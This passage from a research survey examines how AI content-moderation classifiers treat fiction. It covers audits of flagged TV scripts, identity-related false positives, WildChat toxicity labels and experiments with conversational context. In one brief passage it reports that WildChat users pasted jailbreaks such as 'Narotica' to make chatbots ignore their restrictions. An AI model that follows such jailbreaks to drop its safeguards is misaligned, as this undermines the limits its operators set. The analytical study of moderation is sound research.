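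OpenAI did not disclose the score at which each category triggered a flag, but it can be inferred from the outputs. For each category, the threshold lies between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) later repeated this inference in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*. The table gives a range where these two bounds still differ after rounding.

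| Category | Threshold found by Mahomed and colleagues | Threshold found by Proebsting and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Graphic violence | 0.77–0.86 | 0.71 |
| Sexual content | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Harassment | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Hate | 0.34–0.57 | 0.40 |
| Threatening hate | 0.05–0.12 | 0.11 |
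| Self-harm | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intent to self-harm | 0.20–0.45 | 0.27–0.28 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.009–0.014 | 0.12 |

In the first audit, then, a score of 0.5 meant a flag for harassment but no flag for violence. To compare categories, Mahomed and colleagues divided each score by the lower bound for its category:

normalised score = category score / lower bound.

Any converted score above 1 should be flagged. A raw score of 0.58 converts to about 0.94 for violence, just below that threshold, and about 1.38 for harassment.

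Violence had by far the highest normalised scores in both real and generated scripts. Real scripts also scored fairly high for sexual content and harassment, while hate scores were very low throughout. The endpoint flagged GPT-3.5 scripts most often for *Luke Cage*, *Daredevil*, *Gotham*, *Game of Thrones* and *Arrow*, at more than 45 percent of the scripts for each show. Four of these are superhero series, and *Game of Thrones* is a fantasy series known for its violence.

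Mahomed and colleagues then used a linear regression to predict whether GPT-3.5's scripts were flagged, based on the age rating and genres of the original episode. Because the outcome is yes or no, each coefficient is the estimated change in the probability of a flag with the other variables held fixed. The coefficient for age rating was 0.044, or about 4 percentage points, presumably for each step up the scale. Several genres had larger effects: drama added 26 points, animation 25, science fiction 23, horror 22, crime 17, fantasy 12 and thriller 9. Mystery lowered the probability by 8 points. The effects of comedy and romance were too small to distinguish from zero.

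If the ratings were a good measure of harm, these coefficients would count against the endpoint, because two episodes with the same rating should have had the same chance of a flag whatever their genre. The evidence is thinner than the number of scripts suggests, though. Episodes of one show resemble one another, and the animation result rests on 38 episodes of three shows, whose scripts scored high for harassment. (The animated series in the sample included *South Park*.)

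The ratings also apply to the broadcast episodes, but the regression used scripts written by GPT-3.5. The models seem to have toned some stories down. The endpoint flagged the long synopses more often than the scripts GPT-4 wrote from them, and in one response GPT-4 described the material for an episode of *Sex Education* as potentially explicit but still wrote a script. The 81 real scripts are much better evidence about published fiction than the thousands of generated ones.

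### Script length and depicted violence

The gap between 69 and 18 percent does not by itself show that human screenwriters produce far more objectionable material than language models do, because the real scripts were much longer. They averaged 11,728 words, while the generated ones averaged 576, even though the team chose the prompt that gave the longest results in a pilot test. A real script therefore had about twenty times as much text that could trigger a flag.

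A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the endpoint flags a script whenever any 576-word stretch of it would have drawn a flag alone, and suppose each stretch has the same independent probability p. A real script contains about 20.4 such stretches, so its chance of a flag is

1 − (1 − p)^20.4.

Setting this equal to 0.691 gives p ≈ 0.056. On these assumptions, 69 percent of the real scripts would still be flagged even if a stretch of human writing were less than a third as likely to be flagged as a GPT-3.5 script of the same length.

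These assumptions are crude, because violence clusters in particular scenes and OpenAI's classifier may not have treated a long script as a series of passages (Perspective ignored everything after the first 501 characters). But independent evidence also shows that length matters. Proebsting and colleagues tested five moderation services, and all except Llama Guard gave longer texts more false flags or higher scores. The real scripts in the television audit were also run through the endpoint three times as often as the generated ones, which would have widened the gap slightly further if one positive run was enough to count a script as flagged.

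Half of the TV-PG scripts were flagged, regardless of how that compares with GPT-3.5's output. The scripts' length doesn't explain away those flags, but it does mean that the figure applies to complete scripts. Someone who submits one scene at a time would probably see a lower rate.

A flag on a real script may also have been correct, because OpenAI's violence category covered any depiction of violence, and popular television depicts a great deal of it. The hate category was narrower and covered content that "expresses, incites, or promotes" hatred. This difference may partly explain why violence scores were so high and hate scores so low. Harassment covered abusive language "towards any target", with no exception for fictional targets. Under definitions like these, the 69 percent mostly measures how often television contains what OpenAI chose to label, so it isn't an error rate.

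The same flag can be right under one rule and wrong under another, and *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) accounts for this in its tests. Its "appearance criterion" counts a text as unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, which would cover most war novels. Under a different criterion, blocking a request that merely mentions a harmful procedure counts as an error, although the researchers accept that such blocking may be reasonable in many real settings.

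Mahomed and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT would block much of mainstream television. Sorelle Friedler, one of the senior researchers, told Scheffler that 69 percent of the real scripts "wouldn't make it through the content filters". This goes slightly beyond the data. At the time, ChatGPT responded to suspect text with either an orange warning that left the text visible or a red notice that hid it. The endpoint's output did not distinguish between the two, so the share of scripts that ChatGPT would have hidden could be well below 69 percent. The wider complaint about lost creative freedom, which comedians also make in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), doesn't depend on the exact figure.

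In the audit, the endpoint's flags became more common as age ratings rose, both from TV-PG to TV-14 among the real scripts and across the generated ones. Both results suggest that the endpoint detected mature content, though the groups of real scripts are small because only 81 were divided among the ratings. Showing that it detected harm would require other evidence, such as viewers' reports of distress.

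All of these results concern text-moderation-006, which OpenAI replaced with version 007 within weeks of the audit. The new version behaved quite differently in the team's preliminary tests, and running the old one no longer seemed possible. OpenAI has since moved to its omni-moderation models. The 69 percent figure therefore cannot be reproduced, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a fact about current systems.

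### Plot summaries and identity

Mahomed and colleagues also looked for differences between shows about different social groups, but too few episodes had the relevant tags. Several members of the team pursued the question in a larger audit by Proebsting and colleagues, which covered five services: Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic had published.

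Only two of the audit's seven datasets concern fiction. One contains film plots and the other contains television synopses. Four more contain comments, tweets or forum posts, and the last is OpenAI's test set. Proebsting and colleagues group the plots and synopses with OpenAI's set as "generative AI" data, although the plots and synopses came from sites such as Wikipedia and IMDb.

A plot summary isn't fictional speech in Searle's sense, either. Someone who writes that a puppet fires a gun at a judge is making a true statement about a story, not speaking in character. The audit therefore tests how classifiers treat descriptions of fictional events, and has less bearing on how they treat villains' insults.

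The researchers again used ratings as their criterion. They treated a summary as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or below, or the episode TV-14 or below. They then calculated each service's false positive rate, the probability of a flag on acceptable text, and compared the rate for each identity group with the overall rate:

speech suppression for group i = P(flag | acceptable, group i) / P(flag | acceptable).

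A value of 2 means that the service wrongly flags acceptable text about the group twice as often as acceptable text in general.

The overall rates were much lower than the television audit might suggest. On the datasets that include the plots, OpenAI's endpoint wrongly flagged about 3 percent of acceptable texts, Llama Guard 6 percent and Claude 8 percent. On comments and posts, the rate was about 20 percent for both OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard. This comparison doesn't test measurement invariance, because nobody matched the two kinds of text for harm. Proebsting and colleagues suspect that the plot summaries were easier to judge, since encyclopedias and film databases rarely describe even a gory film in offensive terms.

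The rates varied widely between groups. On the plot datasets, suppression for texts about men reached 5.05 with OpenAI's endpoint and 2.96 with Claude, which wrongly flagged about a quarter of them. Llama Guard's highest value was 2.35, for texts about non-Christian religions. Perspective came closest to equal treatment, with a worst value of 1.22. These differences may partly reflect the plots rather than the identities in them. The researchers used lists of films about brothers, fathers, princes and kings to help tag films as being about men, and stories about kings tend to include wars. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the extra flags on films and shows to identity alone.

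The team read 50 false alarms from each service to see what they had in common. Violence appeared in 32 of Claude's, 30 of Google's, 29 of OpenAI's and 24 of Perspective's, while 34 of Llama Guard's fitted none of the categories. Perspective gave a high score to a synopsis from the preschool cartoon *Peppa Pig* in which the children dress up as their parents. The word "pig" may have raised the score, since it is a common insult in comment sections.

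Unlike OpenAI's false alarms, Claude's show the model misapplying its own instructions. Anthropic's prompt called for blocking text "promoting violence", which is narrower than depicting it, but Claude flagged a one-sentence synopsis about the murder of a call girl. OpenAI's policy would have justified that flag.

### Children's stories and the opposite error

All the errors so far are flags on acceptable stories. In *Kahaani*, Arif, Haroon and colleagues (2024) ran a small test for unsuitable stories that a system lets through. They built software in which one language model writes a story from a child's choices and another checks that it is fit for children. To pick the checker, they collected 100 stories from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, and 50 written by language models. Human annotators had labelled each story as appropriate or inappropriate, and half of the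 Gutenberg stories were inappropriate.

Arif and colleagues count a result as positive when the model judges a story suitable, so their "false positive rate" is the share of unsuitable stories that the model passed. This is the reverse of the term's usual meaning in moderation. GPT-4o did best, passing 9 percent of the unsuitable Gutenberg stories and none of the unsuitable generated ones. The other five models passed 26 to 42 percent of the unsuitable Gutenberg stories, and Gemma-2-27b passed the most.

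This audit is useful because its labels come from people who judged whole stories, and a test of invariance needs that kind of independent judgement. It shows that a verdict of "safe" on a story can be wrong fairly often. However, the numbers are small. The rates for generated stories are all multiples of 12.5 percent, which suggests that only eight of those stories were unsuitable. If so, GPT-4o's perfect result represents eight correct decisions. The main results also omit how many suitable stories each model rejected, so a checker that rejected every story would get a perfect score of zero.

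The annotators looked for violent or explicit material unsuitable for children, and many fairy tales and adventure stories that adults enjoy would fail that test. None of the six models is current.

### Later audits of therapy transcripts and books

*AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how newer classifiers treat legitimate speech on painful subjects. It applies the television audit's method to 258 counselling transcripts, labelled by hand for the study. OpenAI's omni-moderation model flagged 2 percent and Google's ShieldGemma 1 percent. Llama Guard 3 flagged 28 percent, but about nine in ten of those flags came from a category for specialised advice, which is what counsellors give.

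OpenAI's omni-moderation caught only 9 percent of what the annotators had marked as harmful, Google's ShieldGemma 3 percent and Llama Guard 34 percent, so the low flag rates don't show that OpenAI and Google have solved the problem. Balanced accuracy, which averages a system's success on harmful and harmless cases, was between 0.51 and 0.53 for all three, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Counsellors and their clients also talk very differently from characters in a crime drama, so a system that doesn't flag their conversations might still flag a fight scene.

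Books have had less attention than television. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six chatbots about 400 titles. Half had faced formal challenges in American schools or libraries, and the researchers matched the others to them by period and genre. The chatbots refused in only 30 of 40,800 cases (0.07 percent), but they added warnings to about 45 percent of answers on challenged books and 33 percent on the rest.

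The study concerns conversation about books, so a chatbot that discusses *Lolita* calmly might still refuse to handle a page of it. A library challenge also differs from a broadcast rating because it records that somebody objected to a book. The challenged titles include *Beloved* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The chatbots mentioned sexual content in 87.5 percent of answers about challenged books, although Yu and colleagues estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the books contain any. At least some of the chatbots' caution seems to come from a book's reputation rather than its text.

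The two criteria also differ on violence. It was the main reason for flags in the television audit, but people who challenge library books in the United States rarely give it as their main reason, objecting mostly to sex, LGBTQ themes and the treatment of race. In Yu and colleagues' data, violence came up in 86 percent of answers about unchallenged books and 76 percent of answers about challenged ones, probably because the unchallenged group includes many classics with wars and revolutions. An auditor who used library challenges instead of ratings could reach a different conclusion about the same classifier.

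No one seems to have followed up the television audit by running complete scripts or novels through current classifiers, though this has become technically easier. Nayeem and colleagues gave nine recent language models the full subtitles of each film, typically 40,000 to 45,000 tokens (word fragments) of dialogue. For bad language, the models had to list the exact subtitle lines that supported each label. They located strong profanity almost perfectly but did much worse with mild obscenity. An audit that also asked for line numbers could report flags per thousand words, which would remove most of the advantage that short texts had in 2024. Readers could also check whether each flagged line was a threat, a joke or a stage direction.

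## What conversation logs show about flagged fiction

Classifiers score television scripts, which producers and broadcasters approve before they air, but they also score stories that people request from chatbots and that perhaps nobody else will ever read. WildChat is one of the largest public records of such requests. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by putting two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree twice to let the researchers publish their conversations. The first release holds about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, some of them labeled toxic.

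### How much of the fiction carries a toxic label

In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) looked for fiction in the 573,453 English conversations. They first excluded those containing terms such as "python", "linux" and "cover letter", which they took as signs of non-fiction. They then used a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge from the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation whether the user was requesting fiction. Their definition covered anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts", including role-play, erotica, fan fiction and "what if" questions about existing characters.

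To check the model, the three researchers labelled 300 random conversations by hand. Of the conversations the model called fiction, 97 percent were fiction (a precision of 0.97), and it found 94 percent of all the fiction (a recall of 0.94), so the count of fiction is fairly reliable, given the broad definition. The model did worse at identifying sexually explicit conversations, with a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.69.

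Gupta and colleagues give the counts for fiction and for all conversations. The other figures in this table, and the rates and bounds below, are calculated from those counts and do not appear in their paper.

| | Conversations | Labelled toxic | Share labelled toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 195,271 | 67,744 | 34.7% |
| Everything else | 378,182 | 27,126 | 7.2% |
| All | 573,453 | 94,870 | 16.5% |

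Fiction was about five times as likely as other conversation to be labeled toxic, and it accounted for 71 percent of all toxic labels (67,744 of 94,870).

Erotica could account for much of this. The model classed 52,231 of the fiction conversations as explicit. Even if all of them were labelled toxic, 67,744 − 52,231 = 15,513 labelled conversations would remain, or about 11 percent of the non-explicit fiction. The matching figure for conversations that weren't fiction is at most 7.3 percent. The classifiers therefore seem to have flagged fiction more often even when explicit conversations are excluded.

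That conclusion depends on the explicit label, which is the weakest label. Adjusting the count for the label's precision and recall gives 52,231 × 0.84/0.69, or roughly 63,600 explicit fiction conversations. The minimum number of toxic but non-explicit conversations then falls to about 4,200, or 3 percent of the non-explicit fiction. That minimum could easily be zero, because recall was estimated from a random sample of 300 that probably contained only 30 to 40 explicit conversations. The explicit label is also based on only the first three exchanges, while the toxic label covers the whole conversation, so a story that turned sexual in the fifth exchange could be labelled toxic but not explicit.

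Later work on a larger release of WildChat suggests that the explicit share is indeed higher. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) extracted 275,635 story prompts and classed 43.5 percent of them as explicit, against 8.5 percent of WildChat overall. Their category is wider, since it includes fetish content and body humour, and they counted prompts rather than conversations. Their detector also had much higher recall, at 0.97. They found many erotic and toxic prompts in the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic, so that label isn't reliable either.

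### Sex, length and a few very busy users

A conversation is labeled toxic if either Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation endpoint flagged even one turn, by the user or the chatbot. Zhao and colleagues also set a low threshold for Detoxify: 0.1, far below the 0.7 or 0.8 that is common for comments.

Sexual content accounted for 88.5 percent of the user turns that OpenAI's endpoint flagged, according to Zhao and colleagues. Violence, the main trigger in the television-script audit, came up in under 1 percent of turns. If an adult asks for and gets a love scene between two adult characters, the flag correctly identifies sexual content, but it is hard to identify anyone who was harmed. The combined label does not distinguish that scene from sexual material about children, which OpenAI places in a separate category.

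Many users pasted in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions, so some of the labeled text isn't fictional speech. One jailbreak, known as Narotica, appears 3,903 times across 211 users and consists mostly of rules for writing explicit stories. A classifier that flags it is flagging a user's sincere instructions, not a character's words.

Longer conversations are more likely to be flagged because one flagged turn is enough to flag the whole conversation. In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) ran the same two classifiers on 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five chatbot services. OpenAI's endpoint flagged about 3 percent of turns but 9.4 percent of conversations.

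Could longer conversations explain the whole gap in WildChat? Suppose every exchange has the same independent probability q of a flag, so that a conversation of n exchanges gets the label with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. To produce rates of 34.7 and 7.2 percent, fiction would need

ln(1 − 0.347) / ln(1 − 0.072) ≈ 5.7

times as many exchanges per conversation as everything else. The average WildChat conversation, across all languages, has only about 2.5. If fiction makes up a third of the total, the other conversations would then have to average slightly less than one exchange each, which is impossible. Extra exchanges are therefore unlikely to explain everything, although story turns may also be wordier, which tends to attract flags too.

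The heaviest users are a bigger problem for the headline figures. Two percent of the fiction users, apparently about 200 people, produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. The most prolific user started thousands of conversations with nearly the same scene, in which a character from the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!* goes into labour. Each conversation counts separately, so a classifier that flagged the scene once may have flagged it thousands of times.

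Characters from that game appear in 22,381 fiction conversations. The toxic-label rate in the rest of the fiction would be 26 percent if all of these conversations carried the label, and 39 percent if none did. Both figures are well above 7 percent, but it is uncomfortable that one game can affect the rate that much.

When Gupta and colleagues kept only one conversation per user, fiction's share of WildChat fell from 34 percent to 7.1 percent. They don't report how the toxic rates changed, but if those had stayed the same, fiction would account for about 27 percent of toxic labels instead of 71 percent. The 71 percent figure describes the contents of the archive and shouldn't be used to describe what typical users do.

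*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared the larger WildChat release with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Copilot and found that WildChat leans heavily towards proficient "power" users. Zhao and colleagues suspect that its anonymity also attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid on a service that required registration.

### How often the two classifiers agree

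Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers over the same WildChat turns and reported how often each one flagged a turn. Their results allow a small test of convergent validity, the requirement that measures of one construct should agree. The last row of the table follows from their figures.

| | User turns | Chatbot turns |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify flagged | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| OpenAI's endpoint flagged | 6.05% | 5.18% |
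| Either flagged | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Both flagged | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| Both, as a share of either | 36% | 38% |

So when at least one classifier flagged a turn, both did only a little over a third of the time. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, since two tools flagging user turns independently would both have flagged about 0.5 percent of them (0.0812 × 0.0605), not 3.73 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.49 for user turns and 0.53 for chatbot turns. The tools evidently respond to some of the same things, but their flags differ too much for them to be interchangeable.

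Part of the disagreement is expected, because Detoxify was trained on raters' reactions and OpenAI's endpoint was based on a written policy. Detoxify's low threshold also adds flags that a higher one would remove. Nearly half of WildChat's turns are in languages other than English, and Detoxify supports only some of those languages. The published overlap covers all of WildChat, so agreement on fiction alone might be higher or lower.

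Zhao and colleagues read some of the turns that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic. They concluded that using both classifiers catches more toxic content, which is reasonable if the main worry is missing some. They don't say how many turns they read or what standard they applied.

The newer logs in *ShareChat* show a similar split. Detoxify flagged more user turns than OpenAI's endpoint did (4.1 against 2.9 percent) but only half as many chatbot turns (1.6 against 3.2 percent). Yan and colleagues had removed the languages Detoxify doesn't support, so those don't explain the difference. They suggest that the two classifiers are calibrated differently for user and assistant writing styles. In role-play, where both the user and the chatbot speak for characters, the choice of classifier could therefore affect which one appears more toxic.

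### What people found when they read flagged conversations

Nobody rated the WildChat stories for harm. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) came closest to a human check on conversations of this kind in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*. They sampled 500 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar archive from 2023, in which OpenAI's endpoint had scored at least one turn 0.25 or higher, and read what led up to the highest-scoring turn. They disagreed with the endpoint in 8 percent of cases. In 4.6 percent they thought it was simply wrong, and in 3.4 percent they thought the text was toxic only in some contexts.

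The endpoint did much better here than the television audit might suggest, but the readers were judging toxicity, not harm. In one example, a user asks the model to play an arrogant young woman who enjoys bullying. The request scores 0.1 and the model's in-character reply scores 0.6. A reader can agree that the reply is toxic and still think the user got what they asked for. Schneider and colleagues found that users had requested or provoked most of the toxic content. This makes it less likely that the content came as an unwelcome shock, though people can ask for things that are bad for them.

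Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, found that its safety classifiers flagged some conversations by mistake and missed others. *Clio* (2024) describes the tool it used, which groups conversations by subject. The classifiers often wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons, such as the fire damage from a paladin's sword. But they flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about "unconstrained" fictional role-play with sensitive themes, and 60 percent in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sex and violence.

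Whether the unflagged conversations were real misses depends on how harm is judged. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed, and treated that rating as correct. Average ratings and flag rates had a correlation of 0.71 across groups of conversations. A high rating for an extreme novel may reflect Anthropic's usage policy, which prohibited sexually explicit content, more than any danger to the person writing it.

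### Separating the fictional frame from the topic

The 35 and 7 percent figures compare stories with everything else people asked ChatGPT for, including debugging and job applications, which rarely mention violence. The whole gap could exist because fiction covers more sex and violence, even if the classifiers treated a fictional stabbing exactly like a real one.

Gupta and colleagues have released their labels for fiction, fan fiction and explicit content. The easiest next step for other researchers would be to count the conversations in each combination of fiction, explicit and toxic, which would replace the lower bound of 15,513 with an exact number. Running a better detector of explicit content on the whole conversation would make that number more meaningful.

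To isolate the frame, researchers would need to compare fiction and non-fiction on the same topic, one turn at a time. WildChat has promising material for this. One user repeatedly asked for a fake news article about a McDonald's milkshake that causes mass food poisoning, and a request to summarise a real outbreak would share much of its vocabulary. With enough such matches, a regression could take the form

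log-odds of a flag = topic + β × fiction + γ × log(words) + user,

where β is the effect of the fictional frame once topic, length and the habits of each user are held fixed. Researchers should fit it separately for Detoxify and OpenAI's endpoint, and for users and chatbots. They should also allow for the date, because chatbot turns became much less toxic after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023.

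If β were near zero, the high flag rate on fiction would mostly reflect what people write stories about. A large positive β would suggest that the classifiers react to fiction itself, or to something that comes with it, such as dialogue. It wouldn't show that they overstate the harm in fiction, because a story and a news summary about the same poisoning may not be equally harmful. Showing that would require independent ratings of harm, including for many turns that neither classifier flagged.

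## Experiments that supply or withhold context

Unlike conversation logs, an experiment that keeps the words fixed can separate the effect of a fictional frame from the effect of what people choose to write stories about. Researchers show the same text to two groups of judges and give one group context as well, such as the comment the text answers. If the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their verdicts beyond chance must come from the context. Researchers can run the same test on a classifier by adding or removing context from its input. If context changes people's verdicts but not the classifier's, people are using information that the classifier doesn't have or doesn't use.

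### The previous comment

Until 2020, nobody had published figures on how often context changes a toxicity label. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers label 250 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. One group saw each comment alone, while another also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2 percent). Nine were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

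These numbers leave the direction uncertain, because 13 coin tosses would split 9 to 4 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time. But a larger sample supports it. Workers labelled 0.6 percent of 10,000 comments toxic without context, and 1.5 percent of another 10,000 with context.

A year later the direction reversed. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, had five new raters judge each of 10,000 news-site comments with its parent, then compared their answers with those of the original raters, who had seen no parent. The share of raters calling a comment toxic fell for 24.3 percent of comments and rose for 9.6 percent. When the team reduced each comment to a yes-or-no label, 94.7 percent of labels stayed the same. So both experiments found that a parent changes about one label in twenty, but in 2020 it mostly added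 toxicity and in 2021 it mostly removed it. (Xenos and colleagues call their result consistent with the earlier one, which doesn't match what the earlier paper reports.)

Wikipedia editors and newspaper readers may argue differently. The 2021 comparison also used new raters for the comments with context, and they never judged the comments alone. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, reanalysed almost all of these comments, apparently with a slightly different cut-off, and found that the original raters called 7.2 percent of them toxic and the new raters 1.2 percent. That is a large drop for one preceding comment to cause, and some of it may be because the new raters were more lenient.

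Classifiers gained little from seeing the parent comment in either study. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several with and without it and found no consistent improvement. Adding the parent before the comment raised Perspective's AUC, the chance that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one, from 79.3 to 81.9 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. Xenos and colleagues found that doing the same reduced Perspective's error only on comments where the parent had clearly changed the human ratings. If context matters for one comment in twenty, a classifier has few examples to learn from and loses little accuracy by ignoring it.

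Later work used more varied context and found that it could make posts seem more or less toxic. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a harmful and a benign conversation around each of 2,520 posts about minorities and women, then discarded the low-quality conversations. When a conversation was added, raters tended to switch their labels to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and to non-toxic for posts about the other five groups. Existing detectors agreed with raters from the targeted groups on 63.6 percent of all test items, but on only 59.6 percent of those with a conversation attached.

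Some newer models do worse when given the parent comment. Yue compared labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, with human labels on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that people had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12 percent of those without the word "you" or a related form, and 51 percent of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 percent. Comments deeper in a thread address someone more often, so toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of replies under Haiku's labels but fell by 0.12 under human labels.

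Among replies, showing the parent message widened the gap between Haiku's trend and the human one from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level, although it should have helped by making clear that "you" is just the person being answered. Fictional dialogue uses "you" often, so a similar bias could inflate its scores. But Yue did not find the bias in a set of conversations between people and chatbots, so it may not affect role-play.

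### News articles and game chat

A parent comment often contains little information about the subject under discussion. Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, instead used news posts and their articles as context. They collected Twitter replies to five Argentine news outlets during the COVID-19 pandemic, and native speakers labelled the replies for hatred against eight kinds of target, including women, the poor and criminals. The team then trained Spanish-language classifiers with and without this context.

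Context improved macro F1, which averages F1 across categories, by 4.2 points for detecting hate speech and 5.5 points for identifying what it attacked and whether it called for action. One article in the collection reported that China was banning the breeding of dogs for food. A reply can attack Chinese people without naming them, so the target is clear only to someone who has seen the article. The team also chose articles likely to attract hateful replies, which gave its classifiers more relevant examples to learn from than classifiers trained on random Wikipedia comments had.

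Even a short description of the context can help models find toxic comments. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) tested language models on 4,500 comments from YouTube and TikTok. Adding two sentences about the video raised recall, the share of toxic comments found, by 0.12 on average without further training. However, someone had to write those sentences by hand, and the sentences sometimes missed what the commenters discussed.

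Online game chat is closer to fiction, because "I'll kill you next round" in a shooting game may be a statement about the match, while an insult in the same chat hurts a real teammate. In *ToxBuster*, Yang, Maricar and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on annotated chat from the game *Rainbow Six Siege*. Its F1 score rose from 77.4 percent without context to 83.3 percent with earlier chat lines and information about each speaker, such as their team.

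Perspective scored only 36.8 percent on the same chat and the best version of Detoxify 45.6 percent, so training on game chat seems to have mattered much more than context did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older tools, because over a third of the lines labelled toxic were spam, which neither was built to detect. Still, it suggests that training on fiction might improve a classifier for fiction more than attaching a plot summary to each line would.

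ToxBuster did worst on threats, with an F1 of 26 percent. Annotators had labelled only 618 lines as threats, and Yang and colleagues report that the model often confused threats with harassment and other offensive text. They suggest that telling these apart requires knowledge of the game as well as the chat history. The results don't show that playful talk of killing caused the low score.

### Teaching a model to recognise quotation

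Sometimes the context that matters is inside the message, as when a reply repeats part of a claim to rebut it. Gligorić and colleagues tested whether such mention is mistaken for use. GPT-4 made this mistake in 20 percent of replies to hate speech and 23 percent of replies to misinformation. The test didn't hold the text fixed, since each reply typically shares only three or four consecutive words with the claim it rebuts.

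Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25 percent of those with quotation marks and 10 percent of those without. The gap was wider for hate speech, though very few of those replies contained quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that people quote the most severe language word for word. Novelists also put most of their characters' insults in quotation marks, and a model can't be relied on to treat the marks as a sign that the words aren't the writer's own.

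Instructions worked much better. When the team explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step, the share of replies to hate speech that it wrongly marked as hateful fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent. The share of real hate speech it caught fell only slightly, from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. For misinformation, the share of replies it wrongly marked fell from 10.2 to 4.2 percent, and the share of real misinformation it caught fell from 92.0 to 89.6 percent.

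A similar instruction about fiction might reduce false alarms on stories, but the task would be harder because writers seldom state that they disagree with what their villains say.

### Changing the definition or policy

How closely a model follows a written policy is a separate question. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025) built definitions of hate speech from interchangeable clauses, such as one listing protected characteristics and another noting that hate can be implicit. They gave these definitions to three fairly small models without any labelled examples. They kept the wording of each clause constant so that a change in the results would reflect which clauses were included.

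The effect of adding a definition depended on the model. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, Llama 3 had a macro F1 of 84.8 percent with no definition and did worse with every definition tested. The test may have been in Llama 3's training data. Mistral improved from 78.6 to 81.7 percent with a detailed definition. Flan-T5 did better with any definition than with none.

One clause, similar to an exemption that a publisher of fiction might write, stated that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, even if they are offensive. With this clause, Mistral's error rate fell from 35 to 23 percent on misleading but non-hateful sentences, but rose from 21 to 29 percent on hate speech in disguised spellings. The exemption therefore seems to have made the model more lenient in general. A definition also doesn't stop a model from reacting to words alone. Llama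 3 misjudged 93.75 percent of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it.

Adding examples to a policy can also backfire. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on random posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4 percent. Gemma 3 flagged 28 percent when the policy's examples were prototypical and 55 percent when they were contextual, and almost all of the increase was false alarms. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6 percent throughout, so the problem doesn't affect every model.

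*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared six general models with four guard models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. The general models differed greatly in the kind of error they made. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of harmless items and missed 8 percent of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent of harmless items and missed 54 percent of harmful ones. The table leaves out one benchmark, on everyday morality, which the guard models were not designed for.

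| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six general models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |

All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but two of them missed far more harmful text. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, and many of its misses fell outside that policy. A story that passes ShieldGemma may therefore still contain harm the model wasn't designed to detect. WildGuard and Aegis look better balanced, although each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the benchmarks.

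Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. All six general models were overconfident. Hu corrected this by dividing each model's log-odds by a constant T, called the temperature:

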